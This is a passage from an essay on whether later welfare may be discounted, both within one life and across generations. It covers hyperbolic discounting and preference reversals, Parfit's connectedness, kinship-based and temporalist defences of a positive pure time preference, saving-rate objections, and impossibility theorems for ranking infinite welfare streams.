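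Strotz did not think that people actually discount this way, and later surveys supported him. In an early study by the economist Richard Thaler, people found $15 at once about as good as $30 in three months, $60 in a year or $100 in three years. Those answers imply yearly rates of 277%, 139% and 63%. They are answers about money, so they do not measure δ, but they do suggest that impatience declines with distance. A common way to model this is a hyperbolic formula, such as

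value = amount / (1 + 0.1 × days)

Suppose someone applies this formula to her own welfare, and can have either 100 units on day 30 or 120 units on day 37.

| Day on which she judges | Value of 100 on day 30 | Value of 120 on day 37 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 25.5 | later |
| 5 | 28.6 | 28.6 | none |
| 20 | 50.0 | 44.4 | sooner |
| 30 | 100.0 | 70.6 | sooner |

She prefers the larger, later amount until day 5 and the smaller, sooner one after that, although neither amount has changed. This is a preference reversal. Under exponential discounting, she would prefer the later amount throughout if her discount rate were below about 2.6% a day, and the sooner one throughout if it were higher.

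A reversal can leave her with less welfare. Suppose she starts with the 100 units on day 30. Today she gladly exchanges them for 120 on day 37. On day 30 someone offers her 75 immediate units for the 120, and she accepts because the 120 now seem worth only 70.6. She ends up with 75 units on day 30 instead of 100, and gains nothing on any other day.

### What the surveys can show

In most surveys, people answer only once, so researchers cannot observe a reversal. They find that someone would take $100 now over $120 in a week, but would rather have $120 in a year and a week than $100 in a year. Callender stresses that this person has not changed her mind, only answered two different questions. He uses three conditions set out by the economist Yoram Halevy to show what is missing from the evidence for a reversal. The table applies them to the example.

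| Condition | This choice between 100 and 120 | must match this one |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | made today, for day 30 or day 37 | made today, for today or day 7 |
| Consistency | made today, for day 30 or day 37 | made on day 30, for day 30 or day 37 |
| Invariance | made today, for today or day 7 | made on day 30, for day 30 or day 37 |

The table contains only three different choices, so if any two conditions hold, so does the third. A single survey can reveal a failure of stationarity, but the person may then fail invariance rather than consistency, meaning she has become more patient by day 30 and keeps to her plan. Janssens, Kramer and Swart put the choices to people in rural Nigeria on two occasions. About 43% were inconsistent, but only about half of those also violated stationarity, and invariance failed more often than either of the other conditions. Some people who changed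 their choice had unexpectedly lost income in the meantime, which is a good reason to want money sooner.

Even a person with no pure time preference can discount hyperbolically. Suppose that both rewards depend on the same payer, who may disappear, and that she does not know the daily risk. If her uncertainty about that risk follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10% a day, the chance that the payer is still there after d days is 1/(1 + 0.1d). This is the same weight as in the formula above, so today she values the two amounts at 25.0 and 25.5. If the payer is still there on day 30, she has learned that the risk is probably low. The chance that he will last another week is then 4/4.7, or 85%, so the later amount is worth 102.1 to her and she waits for it.

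The biologist Peter Sozou derived this curve in 1998 and thought it would lead to reversals. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher at Cambridge, pointed out that it does not, because the person becomes more patient as she learns. Drawing on such research, Callender thinks that people who face high mortality, scarce food or unsafe lodging may be right to discount steeply at first, and that in that case policy should address those conditions rather than treat their impatience as a defect.

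### Fading connections to one's later self

Parfit suggested that a person may have reason to care less about her distant future because her later welfare may be less fully her own, rather than because of its date. A person has direct psychological connections with her later self when she keeps a memory, a belief or a character trait, or carries out an earlier intention. "Connectedness" is Parfit's term for the degree to which such connections hold. "Continuity" is his term for an overlapping chain of strong connectedness, in which each stage of a life shares at least half as many connections with the next as people ordinarily keep from one day to another. A woman of seventy may be continuous with the girl she was at seven while sharing very few direct connections with her.

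Parfit thought that psychological continuity and connectedness both give a person reason for special concern about her future. Connectedness, unlike continuity, comes in degrees, and he argued that if it weakens over the years, she may rationally care less about her later welfare. She would be discounting for lost connectedness rather than for time itself, so someone who will change little should discount little.

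On this view, the restriction could be acceptable to the person it protects. If her concern depends only on connection, the restriction is acceptable to her when her average connection to herself in years 10 to 40 is less than about a third of her connection in year 1. A child will meet that condition more easily than a woman of forty. This result is uncomfortable because it gives the least protection to the adult lives of people who have most of their lives ahead of them. But if at least a third of her concern comes from continuity, which does not fade, the restriction is unacceptable to her however much she changes.

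Ahmed replies that concern which follows connection leads to preference reversals. He reconstructs the view in a simple model where each link has a constant chance of breaking and some kinds of link last longer than others. Suppose half of a person's connection consists of memories, of which she loses 50% a day, and half consists of character traits, of which she loses 20% a day. These rates are unrealistically fast to keep the arithmetic short.

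Her connection to herself falls to 0.65 after one day, 0.445 after two and 0.319 after three. Delaying a benefit from today until tomorrow therefore reduces its weight to 65% of what it was, while delaying it from day 2 until day 3 reduces it only to 72%. The decline slows because the short-lived links disappear first, so durable ones make up a growing share of the rest. Like the hyperbolic discounter, she is more impatient about near delays than about distant ones.

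When day 2 arrives, she is fully connected to herself as she is then, and the curve starts again from that day. Today she would give up 0.71 units on day 2 for one unit on day 3. But on day 2 the day 3 unit is worth only 0.65 units to her, so she trades it back for 0.66. She ends up with 0.05 units less on day 2 and nothing more on day 3.

Giving continuity some weight of its own does not make the discount rate constant. In the formula, continuity behaves like a link that never breaks, so it adds a decay rate of zero to the mixture. A person could instead weight future welfare by the probability that continuity will hold, which may well give a constant rate. But that is a hazard rate, so it cannot justify discounting welfare she is certain to receive.

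One might object that people don't know how fast their memories and traits decay, and could simply assume a steady overall decline. Ahmed answers that if connection ought to guide a person's concern, it ought to do so even after she learns the rates. The problem arises even if she knows only that traits usually outlast everyday memories. She could also avoid reversals by becoming more patient as she gets older, but her concern would then depend on how long she had lived and not only on her connection to the future self.

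This is a serious problem for anyone who acts on Parfit's suggestion afresh every day, but it does not show that connection is irrelevant to self-concern. A defender of Parfit could say that a person's selves on different days have partly different concerns and are failing to cooperate, as two people do when each pursues her own interest and both lose. The person could then solve the problem by committing herself to a plan in advance, while still caring less about her distant future.

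### Whether a reversal is irrational

Both Strotz's standard and Ahmed's reply assume that having preferences someone could exploit is irrational. Callender doubts this. An exploiter would have to know when the person will change her mind and what prices she will accept, and the person may have good reason to believe she will never meet one. Avoiding exploitation also guarantees little else, since someone who discounts at a steep but constant rate can spend her whole fortune on one weekend without ever reversing her preferences between future dates.

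He also asks why earlier preferences should have authority over later ones. If a man buys a bright orange car because he wanted one ten years ago, we find him strange and not especially rational. Over long periods people learn, forget and change their values, so a rule that holds them to old plans needs many exceptions.

That is convincing for choices years apart, but less so for the person choosing between 100 and 120 units, because by hypothesis she has learned nothing and her tastes are the same. She gives up 20 units only because the smaller amount is close. Callender concedes that a constant rate is the right standard where people and circumstances are stable, as when someone sets an alarm for the next morning, though he thinks such cases are rare.

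### From a constant rate to a rate of zero

*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, a draft that Callender lists among his works, contains a new argument for constant discount rates that does not start from exploitation. It distinguishes two kinds of neutrality. Someone who is neutral about tense does not change her ranking of two dated outcomes merely because the present has moved, and so satisfies consistency. Someone who is neutral about calendar dates ranks outcomes the same way if everything, including the moment of choice, moves to another date, and so satisfies invariance. Together, the two conditions imply stationarity, which implies exponential discounting when combined with the standard axioms of utility theory.

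Dates matter to people, which seems to conflict with invariance. Strotz's example was champagne, which is worth more to him on his birthday than the day after. The philosopher Katie Steele suggests treating birthday champagne as a different good with its own value, so that calendar dates affect an outcome's value rather than the discount rate. The draft accepts this solution. Consistency is harder to defend because people's preferences change for good reasons, and the draft suggests that the argument may apply only to people whose preferences are stable.

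Another difficulty is that the conclusion, stationarity, rules out some harmless preferences about sequences. A person might not want fish two nights in a row, even if she would enjoy the second meal as much as the first. Her ranking of tomorrow's menus then depends on what she eats tonight, which violates stationarity. Anyone who finds her preference reasonable must reject either one of the premises or the assumption that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its separate moments.

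The neutrality in this argument is also much weaker than Sidgwick's. A person who halves the weight of her welfare with each day of delay satisfies both conditions, yet she gives next week less than a hundredth of the weight of today. Sidgwick would hardly call that equal concern for all parts of her life. The draft reaches a discount rate of zero by adding a stricter condition, that her ranking of two outcomes must not depend on when either arrives. It suggests that anyone who imposes this condition must give up Hume's view and be willing to criticise a single preference as irrational.

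If the person under the restriction consistently discounts her own welfare at 6% a year, she will accept the restriction and nobody can exploit her. Strotz has no objection to her discounting, but Sidgwick does, because she can give no reason why the 31 units of later harm matter less except that they come later. A weakening connection to her later self would give her another reason, but her discount would then have to follow how much she expects to change, and she would have no grounds for a flat 6% a year.

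## May the welfare of later generations count for less?

Suppose now that the restriction protects adults living today, and that the harm from year 10 to year 40 falls on people born after it takes effect. Today's adults gain 10 units and the people born later lose 31, so no one is trading away her own later welfare. The decision-makers must judge whether the later group's welfare may count for less because it comes later.

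### Why generations might count equally

Most philosophers who have written about this think that it may not. Their main argument has three premises:

1. One person has a stronger moral claim than another only if there is a relevant difference between them, such as greater need, greater desert or a promise.
2. When a person lives is not a relevant difference.
3. Someone who decides on behalf of everyone must give equally strong claims equal weight.

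It follows that, apart from any hazard rate, the same welfare counts the same at every date.

The political philosopher Simon Caney defends the premise about dates on the grounds that living later makes no one less deserving and no one's needs less pressing. Gregory Kavka argued that where a stranger lives has no bearing on whether she is worth helping, and that when she lives should not matter either. Ramsey, whose own rule includes δ, called discounting later welfare "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weak imagination. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, cites more than twenty authors who reject a positive δ, although he disagrees with them.

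Some critics of utilitarianism also reject pure time preference. Nordhaus suggested that Stern's low δ came from the British utilitarian tradition, but Mogensen (2019), in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿?*, points out that Caney rejects utilitarianism, as did Rawls, perhaps its best-known critic in the twentieth century. In a passage quoted on the HET Website, Rawls argued that pure time preference is unjust in a society because the living use their position in time to favour themselves. Greaves reports that Tyler Cowen and Parfit, and later Caney, stressed that later welfare can be equally valuable without anyone having a duty to produce as much value as possible. The fear that a zero rate would demand ruinous saving is therefore not enough to refute their view.

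Greaves gives another objection to δ, which does not rely on intuitions about claims. Suppose Sarah could have a life worth 100 units that starts now or one worth 120 that starts in twenty years, and the choice affects no one else. If we treat each life as a single amount at its starting date, a δ of 1.5% reduces the value of the later life to 89 units. An evaluator who uses that rate must judge the later life worse, although it is better for Sarah and no worse for anyone else.

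A positive δ also discriminates among people who are alive at the same time. If δ is 3% and generations are 25 years apart, the lifetime welfare of people over fifty counts twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's, according to *“Future generations” are already here* (2012), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber.

Public opinion is less clear. In a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick, which Lloyd discusses, 64% of respondents said a death from pollution in a hundred years would be as bad as one next year. But 54% preferred a programme that would save 100 lives now and 50 in twenty-five years to one that would save 55 now and 105 later, which fits a δ of at least 0.8%. Frederick warned that such a question may lead respondents to think later lives should count for less, and that they may doubt whether anyone would save the later lives.

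### Whose ranking the formula expresses

The premise about deciding on behalf of everyone is easier to challenge than the premise about dates. In *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics*, Kelleher (2017) argues that economists need not accept a commitment philosophers have attributed to them. Philosophers usually read the discounted sum as a measure of how good an outcome is from no particular point of view, but an economist may instead use it to rank outcomes from the point of view of a particular society, with its own ties and responsibilities.

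A society might favour the generations closest to it for agent-relative reasons, which depend on one's own relation to the people affected, without holding that later people matter less. Similarly, a man who cares more about his wife than about strangers does not think that strangers have a lower moral status, and he doesn't expect everyone else to put his wife first.

Someone could use a discounted sum without first believing that we ought to maximise welfare. Mintz-Woo (2021), in *A philosopher's guide to discounting*, notes that the economist Tjalling Koopmans derived such a sum in 1960 from a few axioms about ranking endless streams of consumption. A person could accept each axiom because it seems right, and could add separate constraints to protect people's rights.

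Critics prefer to keep the measure of value impartial and state separately how far people may favour their own. This seems the better practice for governments. If a ministry builds partiality into δ, readers of its appraisal cannot tell whether it rejected a project because the project would do little good or because most of the good would go to later generations.

Kelleher thinks δ might be defensible in some circumstances, but he does not offer a general defence of it. He ends with an argument, suggested by the ethics chapter of the UN climate panel's 2014 report, that would be decisive against most current uses of δ if it is sound. At most, he has removed one objection to δ. A defender still needs an agent-relative reason that weakens as people get further away in time.

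Voters' impatience does not settle whether governments may give less weight to the welfare of later generations. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, argues that saying governments must follow their voters only changes the question from what officials should choose to what voters should choose. It also leaves out everyone who cannot yet vote, as the philosopher John Broome has complained.

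### Discounting for kinship

Mogensen argues that we may give each generation less weight than the one before because our family ties to it are weaker. The people of the next generation are our children, or our nephews and nieces, and ordinary morality lets us favour them over strangers. It also lets us favour our grandchildren, though less strongly, and later descendants less strongly still. Even Stern called this the only ethical argument for a positive δ that "has some traction".

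Mogensen uses "kinship" to mean whatever family relation gives people reason to favour one another, whether or not it is biological. On his view, when someone lives doesn't matter in itself, but only as a proxy for how distant a relative they are. This resolves Sarah's case, provided she would have the same parents in either life. Her relatives are equally close to her whenever she lives, so kinship gives them no reason to prefer the earlier life.

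Much of this discount would be optional. A mother may buy her child an expensive present even when a cheap one and a donation would do far more good, but she may also choose the cheap present and the donation. Mogensen thinks that morality requires some partiality toward closer relatives, though much less than it permits. If he is right, a government could choose a discount rate well below the highest that kinship could justify. Nobody is required to favor herself over her own descendants.

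### Grave harms and the non-identity problem

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit objected to basing a standard discount rate on kinship, partly because weak ties do not excuse grave harm. A man may spend his money on his daughter rather than on a stranger's child, but he may not poison the stranger's child for his daughter's benefit. Warming the climate is arguably closer to poisoning later people than to failing to help them.

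Mogensen has two replies. The first uses the non-identity problem, which Parfit himself made famous. Who comes into existence depends on who meets whom and when they conceive, since a different egg and sperm would produce a different person. A large policy affects more and more of these meetings and conceptions as time passes. After a few centuries, perhaps no one alive would have existed under the alternative policy.

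Suppose a society can conserve its resources or use them up. If it conserves them, the people of 2300 will each have a life worth 80 units. If it uses them up, an equal number of different people will have lives worth 60, which they are still glad to live. The usual view is that an act harms someone only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. On that view, using up the resources harms nobody in 2300, because the people alive then would not otherwise have existed. Most people still think using up the resources is the worse choice, and the problem is to explain why.

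The answer depends on what an evaluator compares. Someone who adds up welfare regardless of whose it is can still prefer 80 to 60, so the non-identity problem does not affect the conclusion that equal welfare counts equally. It is a serious problem for anyone who objects to discounting because it permits harm, since they must either give a different account of harm or accept that distant people cannot complain of being harmed. On a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, the welfare of the people of 2300 gives no reason to object to using the resources up.

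Lloyd describes a proposal by Duncan Purves to turn this into a discount rate. The further in the future a person lives, the more likely it is that she owes her existence to the policy in question. If her life is worth living, she is then more likely to have a reason to be glad of the policy, so the costs she bears would count for less. But the proposal covers only policies that change who is born, and it excuses any loss that leaves life worth living, including the kind of loss that made using up the resources seem wrong.

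Tarsney adds that giving less weight to people who do not yet exist would not produce a steady discount rate. Almost everyone now alive will be dead within 90 or 100 years. Until then, a falling weight could roughly track their replacement by new people. After that, everyone will be someone who does not exist today, so there is no reason to give people in year 200 less weight than people in year 100.

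The non-identity problem is also in some tension with kinship. People are normally partial toward particular people, and nobody yet knows which people our great-grandchildren will be. Perhaps someone can have a bond with "my great-grandchildren, whoever they turn out to be", but it would be thinner than the bond between a parent and a child she has raised.

Mogensen also replies that special ties do affect the ethics of killing. Many people think that someone may divert a runaway trolley from five strangers toward one, but far fewer would say so if the one were her own child. This refutes Parfit's statement that such ties make no difference to grave harms. But the example shows only that a family tie adds to the reasons against killing, not that someone without the tie has less protection than a stranger normally gets. Kinship therefore still offers no excuse for seriously harming remote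 descendants.

### Why a kinship rate would have to fall

Parfit also objects that kinship cannot justify a constant discount rate. People have extra concern for their relatives, on top of the concern they owe to everyone. The extra concern can shrink to nothing over the generations, but the basic concern remains, so a remote descendant should never count for less than a stranger living today. Under a constant rate δ she eventually will, so a rate based on kinship has to fall toward zero.

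Mogensen accepts a discount rate that falls over time. Such a rate can lead to preference reversals, which Broome regards as incompatible with rational policymaking. Mogensen replies that a society is not a single person. Its preferences can change without inconsistency because later generations have different relatives to care about, just as two people can disagree without either being inconsistent.

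Lloyd gives an example of the same thing within a single life. A man sets up a charitable foundation while he is married to an archaeologist and has reason to commit its money to a museum of her finds. If he later marries a cancer researcher, he will have reason to fund her work instead. His obligations change because his relationships do, and he might foresee this without being irrational.

These answers work best for plans that span centuries. Voters in 2036 will mostly be the same people as in 2026, with the same children, so it is much harder to attribute a reversal after ten years to new loyalties.

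Parfit's floor, the weight we give a present stranger, is more restrictive than it may seem. At a constant discount rate of 1.5% a year, the welfare of people 500 years from now has a weight of 1/1,710. To justify so low a weight, Mogensen says, we would have to value a benefit to one of us above the same benefit to each of 1,710 strangers alive today. He finds that excessive and thinks the weight should probably never drop below 1/500.

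He also concedes that kinship has no bearing on the timing of benefits to people outside the family. Climate change will hurt poor countries most, and a citizen of a rich country may have no closer tie to their present inhabitants than to their future ones. If so, her δ should be zero when she chooses between funding clinics there now and cutting emissions for the inhabitants' descendants. Because each person has different relatives, there is no single rate for everyone to use.

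### Humanity as a whole

Mogensen tries to remove these limits by treating the decision as a group's rather than an individual's. He argues that on problems such as climate change, the question is often what everyone now alive should do together, and that a group can have reasons that none of its members has. Suppose two mothers can rescue drowning people only by working together, and they have time to save only two of three: one mother's child, the other's child and a stranger. Neither mother has any reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they seem to have most reason to save the two children.

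Humanity as a whole might likewise have a reason to favour the next generation, because its members are "our" children, and to favour later generations less. On this view, no future person is a stranger, and everyone can use the same set of weights. The weight given to later generations still has a floor, however. If we discovered human beings on another planet, we would owe them something, and Mogensen thinks we are not entitled to discount our descendants more steeply merely because no such people exist.

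He leaves open who belongs to this group and how its reasons arise from those of its members. A fair bargain could also explain the rescue more simply, with each mother helping to save the other's child in return for help with her own. If it does, the rescue offers little support for discounting. A bargain among the living favours the people they care about and leaves out those with no one to bargain for them, which is close to what Rawls called unjust. National finance ministries cannot use the argument in any case, since they do not act for humanity.

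### Nearness in time as a tie of its own

Lloyd defends a bolder view, Robust Temporalism, on which nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives, whether or not the people involved are related. He imagines someone who can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in a town in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 in another town in seventy years. Many people he has asked would stop the first. He thinks weak imagination is unlikely to explain their choice, because both towns are full of similar strangers whom we can picture about equally vividly.

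Lloyd's reason is that people in the bunker today and people in the first town five days from now can influence almost all the same future events, while people in the second town in seventy years can no longer influence anything that happened in between. He suggests that people who share responsibility for the same future events have special obligations to one another, as fellow citizens may have. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, also appeal to overlapping concern, alongside special duties, equality and the contingency of later people's existence.

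Lloyd admits that he cannot yet define the degree of overlap, because the future may have no end. This may be enough to sink the account. If acts can have effects for billions of years, the missing seventy years are a negligible share, and the people in one town share nearly as much responsibility with the person in the bunker as the people in the other. The account also gives no extra protection to beings without duties of their own, such as animals and presumably babies, however soon the missile lands.

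The missile case also doesn't support a high rate. Anyone who weights lives equally except for discounting them at δ will stop the first missile whenever δ is above 0.26% a year. Lloyd, like Mogensen, rejects a constant rate. At a constant 1.5%, saving one person today would take priority over saving a billion people about 1,400 years from now, and he thinks no distance in time could justify that.

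### A division of labour between generations

The philosopher Joseph Heath thinks that the usual arguments against time preference are much weaker than philosophers suppose. One of his strategies is to start from judgements about cases and adjust principles to fit them. If a δ of zero implies sacrifices that nobody can believe we owe, then perhaps we should give up the principle that dates are irrelevant.

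Tarsney replies that a limit on sacrifice is not a reason to favour nearer people over more distant ones. Suppose the same sacrifice today could prevent either a disaster that would kill one million people in a hundred years or one that would kill four million in two hundred. The fear of sacrificing too much gives us no reason to prevent the smaller disaster. But with a δ of 1.5%, preventing the smaller disaster counts as better, because each death in year 200 counts less than a quarter as much as one in year 100.

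Heath also argues from how institutions apply moral principles. Few people think distance in space matters in itself, yet we accept that each town looks mainly after its own residents, because local officials know more about them and can help them more cheaply. Each generation might similarly take responsibility for itself and the one or two after it.

This is a sensible way to divide the work of helping people. But even if a town may leave disaster relief elsewhere to others, it must not cause a flood downstream, and Tarsney makes the same point about emissions. He also notes that economists already include uncertainty and cost in their climate models, so adding them to δ would count them twice. Even if we accept the argument's premises, it may support the opposite conclusion, because emission cuts have little effect within 50 years and a large effect within 150.

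### The most that each defence could support

The floor limits how high any discount rate based on kinship can be. The table shows the highest average δ allowed over each span under three views of how little a living stranger may count compared with one of us. The last column shows how many years a government could use Nordhaus's 1.5% before the weight it gave later people fell below the floor.

| Least weight for a living stranger | Over 100 years | Over 500 years | Over 1,000 years | Years at 1.5% |
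|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/500 | 6.4% | 1.25% | 0.62% | 417 |
| 1/10 | 2.3% | 0.46% | 0.23% | 155 |
| 1/2 | 0.7% | 0.14% | 0.07% | 47 |

The same limits apply to Lloyd's view once someone has chosen a floor, although his missile case directly supports only a rate slightly above 0.26% over seventy years. Giving less weight to people who do not yet exist could justify a positive discount rate for up to about a century, while new people replace those now living, and a zero rate after that. Heath's division of labour could justify some priority for the next fifty to seventy-five years, but only for benefits. None of these defences supports applying a constant discount rate indefinitely.

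A floor by itself also does not give anyone a reason to discount as steeply as it allows. At the restriction's break-even rate of about 5.3%, someone harmed in year 40 would have about an eighth of the weight of the adults the restriction protects. A floor of 1/10 would allow this. But most of the people harmed in those years are those adults' own children, and kinship is a reason to give them a great deal of weight. Many parents would put their children's welfare above their own.

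## Sacrifice and infinite futures when nothing is discounted

Mogensen and Lloyd defend δ by looking for something that weakens later people's claims on us. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought it reasonable to ask that all generations count alike, but he still accepted a positive δ because of what seemed to follow from rejecting one. In two lectures published in 1999, he gave two arguments, both of which he credited to Koopmans. The first is that equal weight would oblige people now to save an intolerable share of their income. The second is that equal weight leads to contradictions if the future has no end. In *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) call the first argument "weak" and the second "strong".

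### How much a society would have to save

In the simplest growth model, a society's yearly income is a fixed fraction r of its wealth, and wealth includes skills and natural resources as well as machines. The return r stays the same however much people invest. An ideal planner keeps adjusting saving until r equals the Ramsey rate, δ + ηg, so consumption grows at g = (r − δ)/η. Wealth, K, has to grow at the same pace, which means adding gK to it every year out of an income of rK. The share of income saved is therefore g/r, or

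s = (r − δ)/(ηr)

The table uses a return of 4% and Stern's δ of 0.1%.

| η | Share of income saved | Yearly growth of consumption | Years before people consume as much as if nobody had saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 3.9% | 95 |
| 2 | 49% | 1.95% | 34 |
| 3 | 32% | 1.3% | 30 |
| 4 | 24% | 1.0% | 29 |

With η at 1, a society with an income of 100 initially consumes 2.5 a year. It could have consumed 100 a year forever by saving nothing, and it does not regain that level for about 95 years. After two centuries it consumes about 6,100 a year, and these later gains give the plan the larger sum.

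The economist Partha Dasgupta used this calculation to criticize Stern's climate review soon after it appeared. Britain was then saving about 15% of its income, and Dasgupta (2006), in *Accounting for well-being*, called the 97.5% rate it implied "patently absurd". His criticism is the best-known use of the sacrifice argument, but it is not a case for discounting later welfare, because he had little problem with Stern's δ. He objected to an η of 1, which treats a 1% rise in consumption as equally valuable for a rich person and a poor one.

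Raising δ to 3% while keeping η at 1 would also lower the saving rate, to 25%. Dasgupta (2008), in *Discounting Climate Change*, prefers to raise η, because a higher η justifies a smaller sacrifice now on the ground that later people will be richer, while a higher δ justifies it only because they come later. If consumption is going to shrink, a higher η gives more weight to a pound for later people, while a higher δ still gives it less.

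Raising η also causes problems. Dasgupta compares someone who consumes $360 a year with someone who consumes $36,000. If η is 2, taking 1% from the poor person is as bad as taking 50% from the rich one. If η is 3, it is as bad as taking 93%. He suspects that few people would accept even the first of these trades, though he thinks worries about incentives distort our reactions to it. As η rises without limit, the best saving rate falls to zero and a poor society stays poor forever. He suggests values between 2 and 3, and perhaps higher.

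### Whether the simple model is a fair test

The 97.5% figure also depends on the assumption that returns never fall. If each extra machine adds less than the one before, heavy saving soon stops being worthwhile. *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates* (Smith 2009) shows that in the standard model with diminishing returns, long-run saving cannot exceed capital's share of income, typically about 30%. Smith then put Stern's values into Nordhaus's climate model, and the best saving rate never rose above 32%. With an η of 2, the value Stern later said he would have chosen with hindsight, the rate never rose above 26% and was never more than 4.5 percentage points above the rate that Nordhaus's values gave.

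Technical progress lowers the best saving rate further, because it makes later people richer without anyone having to save for them. In a model that James Mirrlees and Stern published in 1972, productivity grows by 3% a year, δ is zero and η is 2. The best rate is between 19% and 29%, whereas the simple formula gives 50%.

Dasgupta defends leaving technical progress out. His "wealth" already includes knowledge, so any growth in productivity has to come from investment in something. He also thinks a moral principle should be tested in a simple model, since in a large computer model nobody can tell which assumption is producing the result. Smith reports that Arrow went further and wanted the best saving rate to be morally acceptable under any physically possible technology.

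By that standard, pointing out that our economy has diminishing returns is not enough. But our sense of how much it is reasonable to save comes from economies with diminishing returns, and it may be a poor guide to one in which every pound earns 4% forever. Smith's results are a good answer to anyone who rejects Stern's climate policy because of the 97.5%. They do not settle whether an η of 1 would be right everywhere, which is the question Dasgupta cared about.

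### A limit on what people owe

Arrow said it is wrong to *demand* very high saving from any generation, which is a claim about duty. Many moral theories include an agent-centred prerogative, which Greaves describes as a permission to give some priority to oneself and those close to one, even when doing something else would be better overall. Someone who accepts this prerogative can say that saving 97.5% would have the best results but that nobody has to do it. Cowen and Parfit distinguished value from duty in this way.

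Arrow proposed weights that permit each generation to favour itself. Each generation gives itself a higher weight and gives all later generations the same, lower weight. People in 2500 therefore count as much as people in 2200, which no constant δ above zero allows. Dasgupta objects that people may favour themselves in private life, but public officials should not bring such favouritism into policy.

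Arrow's weights also reduce the burden less than one might expect. In the simple model with η at 1 and generations of thirty years, a present generation that counts its own welfare twice as much as that of each later one still starts by saving about 95% of its income. If it counts its own welfare ten times as much, it starts by saving about 80%. Even a large bias toward oneself has little effect because the future in this model is so long. A cap would work better, such as a rule that no generation has to save more than 30%. As Tarsney's two disasters showed, such a limit gives no reason to favour nearer people over later ones.

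### Why undiscounted sums fail

If η is 1 and δ is zero, the saving formula gives a rate of 100%. A society that saves everything never consumes anything, which is the worst plan available. But every saving rate below 100% is worse than some higher rate, so there is no best plan.

Arrow gave an even simpler case. Every generation receives the same income in perishable goods. Only the first generation can invest, and each unit it gives up adds a small fixed amount to the income of every later generation. Because its loss is finite and the gains continue forever, without discounting any investment short of its whole income is worse than a slightly larger one.

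Undiscounted totals also fail to rank ordinary futures. The total is infinite whether every generation has a welfare of 1 or every generation has a welfare of 2, so the totals do not rank the second future higher, although everyone in it is better off. With a δ of 1% per generation, the totals are 101 and 202.

A natural response is to give up the sum and look for another way to rank endless streams. Four conditions seem reasonable:

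1. Completeness: any two streams can be compared, and the comparisons are consistent with one another.
2. Sensitivity: if one stream is better for at least one generation and worse for none, it is the better stream.
3. Equal treatment: if finitely many generations swap their welfare levels, the new stream is exactly as good as the old one.
4. Continuity: changes that are tiny for every generation cannot overturn a clear preference.

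The word "finitely" in the third condition is essential. Compare these two streams:

- P = 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …
- Q = 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

Q is better than P for the first generation and worse for none, so by sensitivity Q is the better stream. But both streams contain infinitely many 0s and 1s, so P can be turned into Q by rearranging infinitely many generations. If equal treatment covered such rearrangements, the two streams would also have to be equally good.

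### What Diamond, Koopmans, Basu and Mitra proved

In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond proved that no ranking meets all four conditions, even with equal treatment limited to finite swaps. An example shows how the conditions conflict. Suppose the first generation has a welfare of 0, and later generations come in ever longer blocks: 1; then 1 and 1/2; then 1, 2/3 and 1/3; and so on. Now suppose the first generation receives the top level, 1, from the block of n generations, and each generation in that block drops one step, the last to 0. The first generation gains 1, and n others lose 1/n each. By equal treatment, the new stream is as good as the old.

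Repeating this with longer and longer blocks keeps the gain at 1 while each loss shrinks toward zero. Continuity then implies that raising the first generation from 0 to 1 without taking anything from anyone is no improvement, which contradicts sensitivity.

Continuity is a moral assumption here, although it looks like a technical condition. It allows us to ignore the n losses of 1/n because each one is small. A utilitarian has good reason to refuse, because the losses add up to 1 however large n is.

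From 1960 onward, Koopmans derived discounting without assuming anything about equal treatment. He kept completeness, continuity and a form of sensitivity, and added two conditions. Stationarity, familiar from choices within one life, here means that if two streams have the same first period, dropping it does not change their ranking. Independence means that the trade-off between two periods does not depend on welfare in other periods. Only rankings by discounted sums with a δ above zero satisfy all these conditions. With a weaker form of independence, Koopmans still proved that the ranking must favour earlier welfare for at least some streams.

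Giving up continuity still leaves difficulties. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no way of scoring endless streams, with higher numbers for better streams, can satisfy both sensitivity and equal treatment, even if each generation can have only one of two welfare levels. Their proof constructs a pair of streams for every real number between 0 and 1. The score would have to jump between the two streams in each pair, with no two jumps overlapping, but the number line does not have room for that many separate gaps.

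Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking can satisfy sensitivity and equal treatment if it does not have to assign scores. William Zame and Luc Lauwers later showed that nobody can write such a ranking down explicitly, so a government could not use one.

### Arrow's acceptance and a reply from his friends

Arrow called Koopmans's theorem a "crushing answer" to those who want δ to be zero. Koopmans did not use it that way. According to Chichilnisky and colleagues, he wanted to describe the impatience of a single consumer, and in 1965 he stated an "ethical preference for neutrality" between generations. Diamond also argued that these results should not decide how to weigh the welfare of future generations. In 2007, Arrow wrote that the argument for limiting carbon dioxide was strong enough to hold under any view about δ.

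The economist Peter Hammond planned a paper with Arrow in which Arrow would respond to a different solution. Arrow died in 2017, before they had a draft. Hammond published the argument the next year with Graciela Chichilnisky and Nicholas Stern.

One solution is to weight each generation's welfare only by the probability that it will exist, as Stern's climate review did. The expected total is then finite if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and there are upper and lower limits to how well any one life can go. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, a future with a welfare of 1 in every year has an expected total of about 1,000, and a future with 2 in every year has about 2,000. The second future therefore ranks higher, with pure time preference still at zero.

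The assumption about population can fail. If population grew by 1% a year forever while the risk of extinction stayed at 0.1%, the expected number of people would be infinite and the sum would again have no finite value. According to the paper, population will eventually level off, and the ageing of the sun, if nothing else, guarantees extinction. But even a one-in-a-million chance that humanity never dies out would make the expected total infinite. The paper suggests a separate term for that possibility, which depends on how well people live in the very long run.

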